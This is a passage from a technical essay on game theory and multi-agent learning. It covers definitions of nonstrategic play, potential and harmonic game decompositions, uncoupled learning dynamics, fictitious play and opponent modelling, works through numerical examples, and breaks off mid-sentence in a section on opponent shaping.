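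The problem also arises with a less artificial player. Suppose Row rounds every payoff down to a whole number and then plays a level-2 quantal best response. Row's score can store the two rounded payoffs by interleaving their digits, and it passes the 2020 condition because 0.2 and 0.7 both become 0. Row is therefore elementary and, by the theorem, nonstrategic. The theorem is correct about this player, because Row is not dominance responsive. If T gives Row 0.7 and B gives 0.2, swapping the two payoffs does not change Row's play. But a person who ignored differences of less than a dollar and otherwise reasoned carefully about everyone's incentives would hardly be nonstrategic in the ordinary sense.

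A score satisfies the ban on smuggling if it gives even one pair of different payoff vectors the same value. The 2020 theorem holds because any such pair can be used to construct two games on which the model fails to be dominance responsive.

Dominance responsiveness is also too permissive because it requires play to change without specifying the direction. A player who uses the quantal formula with a negative λ chooses worse actions with higher probability. A dominant action is its least likely choice, and a dominated action is more likely than the action that dominates it. Its play still changes as required, so if it also predicts its co-player's moves from the co-player's payoffs, the 2020 definition counts it as strategic, even though it favours actions that are worse for it.

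### The 2022 revision

Wright and Leyton-Brown replaced both conditions in 2022. Domination aversion replaces dominance responsiveness and requires a model to avoid an action that is sufficiently worse than another. Formally, the payoffs of all actions except one are restricted to a fixed finite list. For any small probability δ, there must then be a margin ζ such that, if the remaining action pays at least ζ more than some other action whatever the co-players do, the model plays that other action with probability below δ.

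The margin may depend on δ and on the list of payoffs, but it must work in every game that fits the description. For quantal best response with precision λ, a margin of ζ = −ln(δ)/λ is enough. With a precision of 1, an action that is worse than another by 4.6 has a probability below 1 per cent. With a precision of 0.1, the required margin is 46. The condition allows a player to make mistakes when little is at stake, provided that it rarely chooses an action when the loss is large enough.

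The welfare rule also fails this test. Suppose that, whatever Column does, Row can either leave things alone, which gives both players 3, or grab, which gives Row 3 + z and Column 3 − 2z. Grabbing lowers the sum by z, so the welfare rule always leaves things alone, even if z is a million. The player who rounds its payoffs passes, because rounding changes any difference by less than 1, so a large margin remains. The player with a negative λ fails, as it should.

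The revision also replaces the ban on smuggling with a stronger condition, that a score must be either dictatorial or non-encoding. A score is non-encoding if knowing its value never limits any one player's payoff to a bounded range. Formally, for every possible value of the score, every player and every distance b, there must be two payoff vectors that give that value and differ by more than b in that player's payoff. For example, if the score is the sum of the payoffs and equals 7, Row's payoff could still be any number. Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that every linear function of the payoffs is either dictatorial or non-encoding.

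They contrast the sum with the score 10⌊x₁⌋ + exp(x₂)/(1 + exp(x₂)), where ⌊x₁⌋ is Row's payoff rounded down. Payoffs of 3.7 and 0 give a score of 30.5, which shows that Row's payoff is between 3 and 4 and Column's is exactly 0. The revised condition excludes this score because it reveals far too much, even though infinitely many payoff vectors share the value 30.5.

With these changes, the proof works as before, except that the two vectors with the same score must now be far enough apart. The sum gives (100, 0) and (0, 100) the same score, and the gaps between their entries can be widened if the model requires a bigger margin. The revision calls a model weakly strategic if it is other responsive and domination averse, and strongly nonstrategic if it fails either condition. It uses "weakly" because the conditions are deliberately easy to meet, so failing either one is good evidence that a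 model is nonstrategic, but meeting both proves much less.

Even the stronger condition leaves a loophole. Suppose that when both payoffs lie between −100 and 100, the score encodes them exactly, and that otherwise it is their sum. Every score is also the sum of two enormous payoffs of opposite sign, so the function is non-encoding. But h can decode every score as if the payoffs were small, then play a level-2 quantal best response. The resulting model is strongly nonstrategic, yet it plays exactly like a level-2 player in every game whose payoffs stay within the range, so the two can be distinguished only in games with larger payoffs.

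Nobody would build such a score by accident, and it could not be continuous, because no continuous function gives every point in a square a different value. The linear scores that d'Eon and colleagues use in ElementaryNet lose information at every scale, so they avoid the problem. Still, the example is a reason for caution with any player whose payoffs stay in a known range, because a proof that its rule is nonstrategic may depend on games the player will never face.

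### Mixing elementary rules

A person might follow different rules on different occasions, and a model of a population averages over such people. The average of two elementary models is not always elementary. Wright and Leyton-Brown prove this by showing that no single permitted score can reproduce a mixture of maxmax and the welfare rule.

Such a mixture can look strategic. Suppose Row follows the welfare rule with probability 0.22 and maxmax otherwise. Maxmax chooses at random in games 1 and 2, so Row plays T with probability 0.39 + 0.22 = 0.61 in game 1 and 0.39 in game 2. A level-2 player in the quantal cognitive hierarchy model with λ = 1 and τ = 1.5 plays T with the same probabilities, so we can't tell from these two games whether Row predicts Column's move or sometimes cares about the total payoff.

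Raising the stakes does distinguish them. In the grabbing game above, maxmax grabs and the welfare rule doesn't, so the mixture leaves things alone with probability 0.22 whatever the value of z. The level-2 player does so with probability 1/(1 + eᶻ), which is similar when z is 1, at 0.27, but falls to 0.007 when z is 5 and about 0.00005 when z is 10.

In their 2022 revision, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that every weighted average of elementary models is strongly nonstrategic. If the average responds to the co-player's payoffs, at least one of its component rules must do so, and that rule's score can't depend on the player's own payoff alone. For any margin, one can then build a pair of games like games 3 and 4 that the rule plays identically. In at least one of them, the rule gives the dominated action a probability of at least one half. If the rule has weight w in the average, the average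 gives that action a probability of at least w/2, however large the margin. D'Eon and colleagues restate the result as a limitation of mixtures of elementary models, which either ignore the opponent's payoffs or play dominated actions with a probability that never falls to zero.

The result also holds for mixtures that discard uninformative predictions. In games 1 and 2, maxmax predicts a random choice, so a filter drops it and leaves only the welfare rule. The filtered mixture then plays T in game 1 and B in game 2 with certainty, like a level-2 player who makes no mistakes. In the grabbing game, both rules make definite predictions, so the filter drops neither and the probability is again 0.22.

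The 2020 text made a broader claim. Its final theorem says that any function of several elementary models' outputs is nonstrategic if their scores don't jointly smuggle. This proviso matters for the mixture just described, although the text calls it harmless for continuous scores. Both the player's own payoff and the sum are continuous, and subtracting the first from the second gives Column's payoff in any two-player game. The outputs could encode both score tables in the digits of their probabilities, and an unrestricted function could recombine them. A weighted average can't, so the 2022 theorem about averages is more secure.

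### Using elementary rules in sequence

Elementary rules can pass the test if the player tries them one after another. In Wright and Leyton-Brown's example, the player first checks whether any of its actions is strictly dominated. If so, it chooses at random among the others. If not, it follows the welfare rule.

This player defects in the prisoner's dilemma and grabs in the grabbing game, so it is domination averse. In games 1 and 2, Row has no dominated action, so the player falls back on the welfare rule and switches from T to B, which makes it other responsive. It is therefore weakly strategic, although neither step involves predicting what Column will do.

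The difference shows up in another game, where Row's payoffs are the same as in games 1 and 2 but Column now gets 5 more from R than from L, whatever Row does.

| Game 5 | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 3 | 0, 8 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 5 |

Column's payoffs favour R, so a level-2 Row plays B and gets 1. The largest sum is 8, at (T, R), so the two-step player chooses T and gets 0. Increasing Column's payoffs from R further doesn't change this choice, because it raises the sums at (T, R) and (B, R) equally. The two-step player responds to Column's payoffs without using them to predict Column's move.

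Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that no finite sequence of elementary rules can reproduce a quantal best response to a domination-averse co-player. They construct a chain of games in which the rule that produces the answer in one game cannot distinguish that game from the next. In the next game, either the same rule applies and gives a wrong answer, or a rule earlier in the sequence applies instead. Because the sequence is finite, one of the rules must eventually give a wrong answer.

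This suggests a stricter standard than weakly strategic play, and d'Eon and colleagues use one. They call a model "weakly non-strategic" if nobody can write it as a quantal best response to a dominance-responsive model of the co-player. "Dominance responsive" has a new meaning here: when one action beats all the others by a large enough margin, the model must make it the most likely action. (The definition should presumably allow λ to grow without limit, since it would otherwise classify exact best response as nonstrategic.)

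A strongly nonstrategic model is always weakly nonstrategic too, because a quantal best response to such a co-player is other-responsive and domination-averse. The two-step player is both weakly strategic and weakly nonstrategic. It responds to Column's payoffs and avoids bad losses, but game 5 shows that it isn't responding to a Column that follows its own incentives.

This version also means that rewriting maxmax as a best response to an optimistic belief does not make it strategic, because that belief ignores Column's payoffs and so is not dominance responsive. The older usage required only that there be a belief, while this definition also sets a condition on what the belief is based on.

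All these definitions apply to games that are played once by players who see the whole payoff table. D'Eon and colleagues note that games with successive moves, chance or hidden information will need new definitions of nonstrategic behaviour. In some one-shot games, such as zero-sum and potential games, a rule that uses one number per outcome can find an equilibrium, so a nonstrategic model can play them as well as a strategic one.

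## Games in which one number per outcome is enough

Where one number per outcome is enough to find an equilibrium, good play is no evidence that a policy models its co-player's incentives.

### Zero-sum and common-payoff games

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, Column's payoff at every outcome is Row's payoff with the sign reversed. If Row knows this, it needs only its own payoffs to find its equilibrium play. Suppose Row gets 2 at (T, L), 1 at (B, R) and −1 at the other two outcomes. If Row plays T with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p − 1 against L and 1 − 2p against R. Both equal 0.2 at p = 0.4, so Row then expects 0.2 whatever Column does. Row can't guarantee more, because Column can hold it to 0.2 by playing L with probability 0.4. Playing T with probability 0.4 is therefore Row's equilibrium play, and Row can find it by maximizing its worst-case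 expected payoff.

Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that an elementary model can do this calculation with the player's own payoff as the outcome score, and that such a model would treat every game as zero-sum. In game 1, for example, it would play T and B with equal probability, which guarantees 0.5. But L is Column's dominant action there, so a Row player that considered Column's payoffs would play T and get 1.

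In a common-payoff game, all players get the same payoff at each outcome, so Row again needs to know only its own payoffs. If one outcome is better than all the others, the maxmax rule leads both players to it. If several outcomes tie for best, the players have to settle on the same one, and knowing each other's payoffs doesn't help. The Hanabi policies that scored well with themselves and badly with each other had this kind of problem. A policy that adapts to its partner's conventions is modelling the partner's behaviour, but it has nothing to learn about the partner's goals, which are the same as its own.

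The test of other responsiveness also cannot be run within either class of games, because it compares two games that differ only in the co-player's payoffs. In a zero-sum or common-payoff game, changing Column's payoffs changes Row's too.

The zero-sum argument works only for two players. Adding a passive third player whose payoff brings the total to zero turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game, but the first two players still have the same reasons to think about each other. Six-player poker is also zero-sum, but a player's own payoffs don't determine each opponent's payoffs.

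### Potential games

Monderer and Shapley defined a much larger class of games in 1996. A game is an exact potential game if there is one function P of the outcome such that, whenever a single player i changes its action from a to a′ while the others keep theirs,

P(a′, others) − P(a, others) = uᵢ(a′, others) − uᵢ(a, others),

where uᵢ is that player's payoff. The same function has to work for every player. *The Oversight Game* (2025) traces the idea back to Rosenthal, who showed in 1973 that congestion games have such a function. In a congestion game, players choose among shared facilities, such as roads, and the cost of a facility depends on how many players use it. Monderer and Shapley showed that every exact potential game is equivalent to some congestion game.

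One can check whether a potential function exists by looking at four-move cycles, in which two players take turns changing their actions until they are back at the outcome where they started. Each move changes the payoff of the player making it. Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, states that a game is a potential game exactly when these changes add up to zero over every such cycle.

In one prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Starting from mutual cooperation, Row defects and gains 2, then Column defects and gains 1. Row returns to cooperating and loses 1, then Column does the same and loses 2. These changes sum to zero, so this is a potential game. In matching pennies, where the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, the loser can always gain 2 by switching. Four such switches return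 the players to the start with a total gain of 8, so the game has no potential function.

We can construct the function by giving any one outcome the value 0, then moving to the other outcomes one player at a time and adding the mover's change in payoff at each step. The four-move condition ensures that every route to an outcome gives it the same value. The starting value is arbitrary, so adding a constant to P gives another valid potential function.

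For the prisoner's dilemma, this gives 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 if only one player defects and 3 if both do. In game 1, if (T, R) is set to 0, then (T, L) is 3 because Column gains 3 by switching from R to L. Row loses 1 by moving from T to B, so (B, L) is 2. Column then loses 1 by moving from L to R, so (B, R) is 1. The table shows the values for all three games, with cooperation as the top row and left column in the prisoner's dilemma.

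| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Game 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Game 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

A potential game has the same equilibria as the common-payoff game in which every player receives P, because when one player changes its action, its payoff changes by the same amount in both games. The outcome with the highest P is therefore always an equilibrium. This outcome is (T, L) in game 1, (B, R) in game 2 and mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma shows that players can do badly even where P is highest, because changes in P reflect only how a player's move affects its own payoff, not how it affects the other player's.

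### Why a potential function is not an outcome score

An outcome score applies one fixed formula to the payoffs at each outcome, so two outcomes with the same payoffs always get the same score. The potential function depends on differences in payoff between outcomes, and it can give different values to outcomes with the same payoffs.

For example, suppose Row gets 1 at (B, L), Column gets 1 at (T, R), and all other payoffs are 0. Both players get 0 at (T, L) and at (B, R), so any outcome score is the same for these two outcomes. But Row gains 1 by moving from (T, L) to (B, L), and Column gains nothing by then moving to (B, R). P must therefore be 1 higher at (B, R) than at (T, L).

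Wright and Leyton-Brown say that one can compute an equilibrium of a potential game from the values that a potential function P assigns to outcomes. This is true if the player is given P, since the player then only has to find its maximum. But constructing P takes both players' payoffs, so whoever supplies it has already taken Column's incentives into account. Agents trained with P as their shared reward are in a common-payoff game and don't need to know the original payoffs.

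Without that help, no elementary model can play the equilibrium in every potential game. Games 1 and 2 are both potential games with a single equilibrium, and Row's equilibrium action switches from T to B although only Column's payoffs differ. A model whose score depends only on Row's payoff therefore plays the wrong action in at least one of them. Any other permitted score gives identical tables for some pair of games like games 3 and 4, in which Row's dominant action differs. Those are also potential games, because Column is always indifferent and Row's gain from switching is the same in both columns, so a model using such a score plays the wrong action in at least one game of the pair.

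A fixed formula can still succeed in particular games. In games 1 and 2, P happens to equal Column's payoff, so a pure altruist who aims for Column's highest payoff plays the equilibrium action. In the prisoner's dilemma, the altruist cooperates, which is not an equilibrium action.

The same formula, the player's own payoff, works for all zero-sum games. Wright and Leyton-Brown say that a caveat like the one for zero-sum games applies to their other examples, but no single elementary model plays every game as though it were a potential game.

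### Splitting a game into three parts

Most games are not potential games, but Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) prove in *Flows and Decompositions of Games* that every finite game can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a potential part, a harmonic part and a part they call "nonstrategic". They use this term for payoffs rather than players, to mean the part of a player's payoff that depends only on what the others do.

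Game 5, whose payoffs are in the first row of the table below, contains all three parts. A player's nonstrategic part is the average of its payoffs over its own actions, taken separately for each action of the other player. If Row plays T, Column gets 3 or 8, an average of 5.5. If Row plays B, Column gets 0 or 5, an average of 2.5. Row's average is 0.5 whatever Column does. Subtracting these averages leaves the payoffs that matter for each player's own choice.

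The four-move cycle then separates the other two parts. From (T, L), Row moves to B and loses 1, Column moves to R and gains 5, Row moves back to T and loses 1, and Column moves back to L and loses 5. The total is −2, so game 5 is not a potential game. The harmonic part is this total spread evenly, or −0.5 per move. The remaining changes are −0.5, 5.5, −0.5 and −4.5. They add up to zero, so they come from a potential game.

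| | T, L | T, R | B, L | B, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 5 | 1, 3 | 0, 8 | 0, 0 | 1, 5 |
| Nonstrategic part | 0.5, 5.5 | 0.5, 5.5 | 0.5, 2.5 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| Potential part | 0.25, −2.25 | −0.25, 2.25 | −0.25, −2.75 | 0.25, 2.75 |
| Harmonic part | 0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, 0.25 | −0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, −0.25 |

The harmonic part is matching pennies for small stakes, where Row wants to match and Column wants to mismatch. It is a minor part of the game, since the squared payoff changes of the four moves add up to 52 and the potential part accounts for 51 of that. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses the same decomposition to measure how close a game is to being a potential game, and relates this to whether learning converges.

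Candogan and colleagues call a game harmonic if it has no potential part, and prove that choosing uniformly at random is always an equilibrium of a harmonic game. Rock-paper-scissors is harmonic, so a level-0 player who chooses uniformly at random is already playing the equilibrium.

The nonstrategic part does not affect the equilibria, but it can determine whether they are good for the players. In the prisoner's dilemma, removing this part leaves each player with −1 if both cooperate and 0.5 if both defect. Defection is still dominant, but mutual defection is no longer worse for both players than mutual cooperation. The dilemma comes entirely from the benefit each player's cooperation gives the other.

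The nonstrategic part also explains why the welfare rule wrongly plays T in game 5. Column gets 3 more on average when Row plays T, which raises the sums for T but doesn't affect Column's choice. Without the nonstrategic part, the sums are −2 at (T, L), 2 at (T, R), −3 at (B, L) and 3 at (B, R). The welfare rule then plays B, the equilibrium action.

### Markov potential games

Because actions in a Markov game also affect which states come next, Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define the potential in terms of whole policies. An agent's value Vᵢ is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A game is a Markov potential game if, from every starting state, a change in one agent's policy changes that agent's value and the potential Φ by the same amount. Equivalently,

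Vᵢ(all policies) = Φ(all policies) + Uᵢ(the other agents' policies),

where Uᵢ is the counterpart of the nonstrategic part, since agent i can't affect it.

A game can lack a potential function even if every state, considered separately, is a potential game. Suppose the players' first choices give them both a payoff of 0 and determine the next state. If the choices match, the next state gives Row 1 and Column −1 whatever they do there, and if they differ, these payoffs are reversed. Nobody's action affects the immediate payoffs in any state, so each state is trivially a potential game. But the game as a whole is matching pennies, which has no potential function. One sufficient condition for the whole game to have one, also listed in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that every state is a potential game and the players' actions don't affect which state comes next.

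Conversely, Leonardos and colleagues show that a Markov potential game can contain zero-sum states. Some zero-sum games are themselves potential games. For example, if each of two players can take 1 from the other, their payoffs always add up to zero, and the number of players who take is a potential function.

Leonardos and colleagues prove that agents can reach an equilibrium of these games without any information about each other's rewards. In independent policy gradient, every agent repeatedly adjusts its own policy in the direction that most increases its own value. Each adjustment changes the agent's value and Φ by the same amount, so together the agents increase Φ, although none of them computes it. They reach a point where no agent can gain more than ε by changing its own policy, and the number of steps this takes grows at most in proportion to 1/ε². If the agents have to estimate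 the direction from samples of play, the bound grows in proportion to 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies it by 64.

Games 1 and 2 are the simplest case, with only one state. Suppose both players start at 50:50 in game 1 and, at each step, change the probability of their first action by 0.1 times the slope of their own expected payoff with respect to that probability. At first, T and B are equally good for Row, so only Column moves, and the probability of L rises to 0.7. T is now slightly better for Row, whose probability of T rises to 0.54 and then 0.62, while the probability of L reaches 1. Row plays T with certainty after seven steps. In game 2, the same procedure leads Row to play B.

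Row's final play therefore depends on Column's payoffs, even though the learning procedure never uses them. Column's payoffs affect Column's behaviour, which changes the reward from each of Row's actions. Someone who trained one policy in each game and compared the policies would see the same switch as in a level-2 player.

Guo and colleagues extended these results in 2025 by introducing Markov α-potential games, in which the change in an agent's value can differ from the change in the potential by up to α. However, *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) notes that good performance within a limited time is still much harder to guarantee when the agents learn fully independently.

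Convergence guarantees are usually weaker outside potential and zero-sum games. *Dynamics and Convergences for Markov Coevolutionary Opinion Formation Games* (2026) contrasts convergence to Nash equilibria in those two classes with general Markov games, where results guarantee only correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, the players' actions may depend on a shared signal, and no player gains by ignoring its part of the signal. However, *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) cites a proof by Höfer and Soner that learners who see only the public state and their own rewards converge in some general Markov games, under a condition called strong monotonicity. Convergence to an equilibrium is therefore poor evidence of opponent modelling even outside potential games.

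### Which games can reveal opponent modelling

A useful test game must give Row a reason to care about Column's payoffs. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma doesn't, because defection is Row's best action whatever Column does. No change in Column's payoffs alters this, so a player with a perfect model of Column and a player with none should both defect. Two-player zero-sum games and common-payoff games are also unsuitable, for the reasons above. In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player also looks the same as one who picks at random.

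A game can also fail because Row has too little at stake. Suppose Row gets 1 for matching Column and 0 otherwise, while Column gets 1 for mismatching. In equilibrium, both play 50:50. If Column's payoff at (T, R) rises from 1 to 3, Row's equilibrium probability of T falls to 0.25, although Row's own payoffs haven't changed. In principle, Row is responding to Column's incentives, but when Column plays its equilibrium mix, both of Row's actions earn the same, so Row loses nothing by staying at 50:50.

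Games 1 and 2 avoid both problems, since the right choice is worth 1 to Row and the wrong one 0. But they don't separate a level-2 player from one who follows the welfare rule or from a pure altruist, as game 5 does. Game 6, a further control, is game 1 with 5 added to Column's payoff whenever Row plays B. This changes only the nonstrategic part of Column's payoff, so Column still prefers L by the same margins and P stays the same.

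| Row's rule | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 5 | Game 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-2 (random level-0) | T | B | B | T |
| Welfare | T | B | T | B |
| Pure altruist | T | B | T | B |
| Fairness | Random | Random | B | T |
| Maxmax, maxmin or minimax regret | Random | Random | Random | Random |

A player who predicts Column from its incentives should ignore the change from game 1 to game 6, whereas the welfare rule switches from T to B. This control is imperfect because it assumes that Row expects Column to compare its own actions. If Row instead expects Column to follow the maxmax rule, adding to the nonstrategic part can, in some games, move Column's highest payoff to the other column and so change Row's prediction.

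Even four games may not be enough if play is noisy. A level-2 player with quantal responses and λ = 1 plays T with probabilities of 0.68, 0.32, 0.27 and 0.68 in games 1, 2, 5 and 6. A population in which 36 per cent follow the welfare rule and the rest follow the fairness rule plays T with similar probabilities of 0.68, 0.32, 0.36 and 0.64. The two can be distinguished by raising the stakes, as with the mixture of maxmax and the welfare rule. With payoffs ten times as large, the level-2 player chooses its better action more than 99.9 per cent of the time in every game.

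Traffic is a more natural setting for the same test. A toll on a stretch of road that only the co-player can use changes only the co-player's payoffs, and the game is still a congestion game. A driver who sees the toll, expects the co-player to avoid that route and immediately picks a different road is responding to the co-player's incentive. If the driver changes roads only after several days of different traffic, it may just have learned from its own travel times.

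## Learning rules and what they use about the co-player

A driver who changes roads after several days of changed traffic has responded to the toll without seeing it. The one-shot definition doesn't cover this driver, and d'Eon and colleagues leave games with successive moves to future work.

The test of other responsiveness applies directly to a policy that takes payoffs as input, such as one trained on many games with the payoffs shown. For any other policy, the test must be applied to the training procedure, by retraining with different payoffs for the co-player.

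Retraining alone is too easy a test because the independent gradient learners of the previous section pass it, even though Column's payoffs affect them only through Column's behaviour. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) calls this an indirect dependence. An experimenter can remove it by making Column follow the same script of actions in both games. An independent learner then has identical experiences in both and, with the same random seed, learns the same policy, whereas a rule that takes Column's payoffs as input may still learn a different policy in each game.

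Game theorists have a word for rules without the direct dependence. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning process uncoupled if each player i changes its mixed play according to

dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ),

where x is everybody's current play and uᵢ is the player's own payoff function. If a player's own payoffs are the same in two games, it adjusts in the same way at every x. Being uncoupled is thus the opposite of being other responsive, applied to changes in play instead of to play itself. Hart and Mas-Colell consider the restriction natural, because what other players do is much easier to observe than why they do it.

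### Rules that use only the agent's own rewards

Independent Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(a) for each action. In a repeated one-shot game, after taking action a and receiving reward r, the agent sets

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)),

where α is a step size between 0 and 1. In a Markov game, the estimates also depend on the state, and r gains a term for the discounted value of the next state.

In the policy gradient methods of the previous section, the agent's value V¹(θ¹, θ²) depends on its own policy parameters θ¹ and on the co-player's, θ². The agent can still use its own sampled rewards to estimate how to change θ¹, without knowing θ². *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calls an agent that learns this way a naive learner.

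No-regret rules guarantee that, over a long run, the player earns on average almost as much as the best single action would have earned against the same co-player moves. Wright and Leyton-Brown observe that many of these rules need only the agent's own payoffs and take little computation. If everybody uses one, average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by ignoring the shared signal and always taking one fixed action. The bandit versions learn only from the reward of the action just taken, so they don't even need the agent's own payoff function. Some researchers call such rules "radically uncoupled".

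### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, a rule from 1951, the player counts the co-player's past actions, takes their frequencies as its belief and best responds:

next action = the a that maximises Σ f(b) · u(a, b),

where f(b) is the share of past rounds in which the co-player chose b.

Suppose Row starts with an imaginary count of one L and one R, so that its belief is defined in round 1. Column always chooses its dominant action, which is L in game 1 and R in game 2.

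| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row's belief in L, game 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Row's play, game 1 | Random | T | T | T |
| Row's belief in L, game 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Row's play, game 2 | Random | B | B | B |

Row makes the same first move in both games. Its moves differ from round 2 onwards because Column's actions have revealed Column's preferences. A level-2 Row that sees the payoff table makes the right choice in round 1.

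A player can have beliefs about a co-player without using the co-player's payoffs. In fictitious play, the player forms an explicit belief about Column and best responds to it, which makes the rule strategic in the sense that most of the literature uses. The rule is still uncoupled, because the best response depends only on observed play and the player's own payoffs.

An independent Q-learner can make the same moves without any beliefs. Suppose both of its estimates start at 0.5, α is 0.5, and it always chooses the action with the higher estimate. If it opens with T in game 2, it earns 0, so its estimate for T falls to 0.25 and it plays B from then on. In game 1, opening with T earns it 1, so it keeps playing T. If the two learners break the first tie the same way, their records are identical in both games.

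The two learners' records of play differ if Column's payoffs switch from game 1's to game 2's after eight rounds. The fictitious player has seen L eight times, so it keeps playing T for eight more rounds and earns nothing. The Q-learner's estimate for T has risen to 0.998. One round without a reward halves it to 0.499, just below the 0.5 for B, so the Q-learner switches to B in the next round. The Q-learner adapts faster here, even though it has no belief about Column, because it weights recent rounds more heavily.

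As in the first section, the same rule can be described using either past payoffs alone or a belief about the co-player and a growing confidence in it. A common no-regret rule gives each action a probability proportional to exp(η · S(a)), where S(a) is the total that action a would have earned so far and η is a constant. After t rounds, S(a) equals t times the expected payoff of a against the co-player's observed frequencies. The rule is therefore a quantal best response, with precision λ = ηt, to the belief a fictitious player would hold without the imaginary counts.

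### Learned models of the co-player

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network usually takes the place of the table of counts. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compare several such designs and introduce their own, called MIX. It has four encoders, which are recurrent networks that read the agent's own observations and previous actions. Each encoder f produces a summary vector, from which a decoder h has to predict one target y. The targets are the opponent's next action, the opponent's current observation, a future state of the game and the agent's own future rewards. For the first three, training minimises the squared error

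‖h(f(observation, previous action)) − y‖².

The reward encoder is instead trained to make its vector as informative as possible about future rewards. Another layer learns how to weight the four vectors and passes the mixture to the policy. The decoders and the data on the opponent's observations and actions are needed only in training.

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues tested MIX in a small poker game, a predator–prey chase, a food-gathering task and a football scenario with six opponents. In most settings, it matched or beat three existing opponent-modelling methods and a baseline without opponent modelling. One of these methods, which represents the opponent's intention as a future state, did worse than the baseline in a version of the chase. An opponent-modelling module can therefore reduce performance if it predicts the wrong thing.

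The baseline is a feed-forward network with no memory, whereas MIX's encoders are recurrent, so some of MIX's advantage could come from remembering the episode rather than from modelling other agents. A recurrent baseline without the prediction targets would be a cleaner control.

In two of the four environments, the encoder that most influenced the mixture was the one that predicts the agent's own future rewards. Its target contains information about the opponent only through the opponent's effect on those rewards, which is also how an independent learner finds out about its co-players. A module's name is therefore not a reliable indication of what it represents.

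### What uncoupled rules cannot guarantee

None of the rules so far uses the co-player's payoffs, which makes them uncoupled, and Hart and Mas-Colell prove that this limits what they can reach. For some families of games that each have exactly one Nash equilibrium, no single uncoupled process reaches the equilibrium of every game in the family from every starting point.

Their proof for games with finitely many actions uses three players in a circle, each with two actions. Each player wants to mismatch the next one. Player i earns aᵢ for playing its first action while the next player plays its second, 1 for the reverse, and 0 for matching. The three players can't all mismatch the next one, as *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) notes in a restatement, so the only equilibrium is mixed. If every aᵢ is 1, each player chooses each action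 with probability 1/2 in equilibrium.

If a₃ is raised to 1.1, player 1 has to play its first action with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524, to keep player 3 indifferent, while the others stay at 0.5. A process that converges in this game must therefore leave player 1 at rest at 0.524. Player 1's own payoffs haven't changed, and an uncoupled rule doesn't use a₃, so player 1 must also rest at 0.524 in the original game, where the equilibrium probability is 0.5.

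The same argument works for any value near 0.5 and for each player, so no player corrects its own small deviation when the other two are at 50:50. This makes the three diagonal entries zero in the matrix that describes how small deviations grow or shrink. Their sum would have to be negative for all deviations to die out, so the process can't be stable at the equilibrium. The logic is similar to that of games 3 and 4, which give a rule the same input but require different play.

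The conditions of the theorem are narrow:

- Time is continuous and the process is deterministic.
- The direction of change depends only on current play, so the players have no memory.
- The functions Fᵢ are smooth, and small deviations from an equilibrium have to die out at an exponential rate.
- The family contains every game whose payoffs are close enough to those of one particular game, such as the circle with all aᵢ equal to 1.

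The result concerns a guarantee across a whole family of games, so an uncoupled rule may still reach equilibrium in any single game. Hart and Mas-Colell list classes in which uncoupled processes converge, including two-player zero-sum games, two-player potential games and games that players can solve by repeatedly eliminating dominated actions. Games 1 and 2 belong to the last two classes, because each has a potential function (its values are listed in the previous section) and eliminating Column's dominated action settles Row's choice. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that in zero-sum and potential games, a player's own payoffs already carry information about the other player's payoffs.

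Relaxing the other conditions also helps. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes uncoupled processes that use auxiliary variables to find the mixed equilibrium of the 2003 counterexample. Earlier work used these variables to forecast the other players' actions a short time ahead. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, which followed the counterexample, allows random experimentation and memory. Remembering the last two rounds is then enough to reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in any game that has one. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) adopts a broader definition of "uncoupled" that already includes such rules, since it lets each player use its own payoffs and the full history of play.

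The theorem does not imply that a trained network which reliably finds equilibria must be using its co-players' payoffs. Trained networks learn in discrete steps from random samples, and their policies often have memory. Many optimisers also keep running averages of past gradients, and the theorem does not hold for learning rules with auxiliary variables of this kind.

### Rules that use the co-player's payoffs and learning

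A naive learner treats its co-player as fixed, even when the co-player is also learning. Opponent-shaping methods are designed to influence what the co-player learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) divides them into methods that include the co-player's update in the agent's own, and methods in which the agent learns from experience how its actions affect the co-player's updates.

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, is the best-known method of the first kind. A LOLA agent assumes that the co-player is about to take one naive step, Δθ² = η∇₂V², where ∇₂ is the slope with respect to θ². It then tries to increase its own value after that step, V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²). Foerster and colleagues approximate this value to first order and arrive at the update

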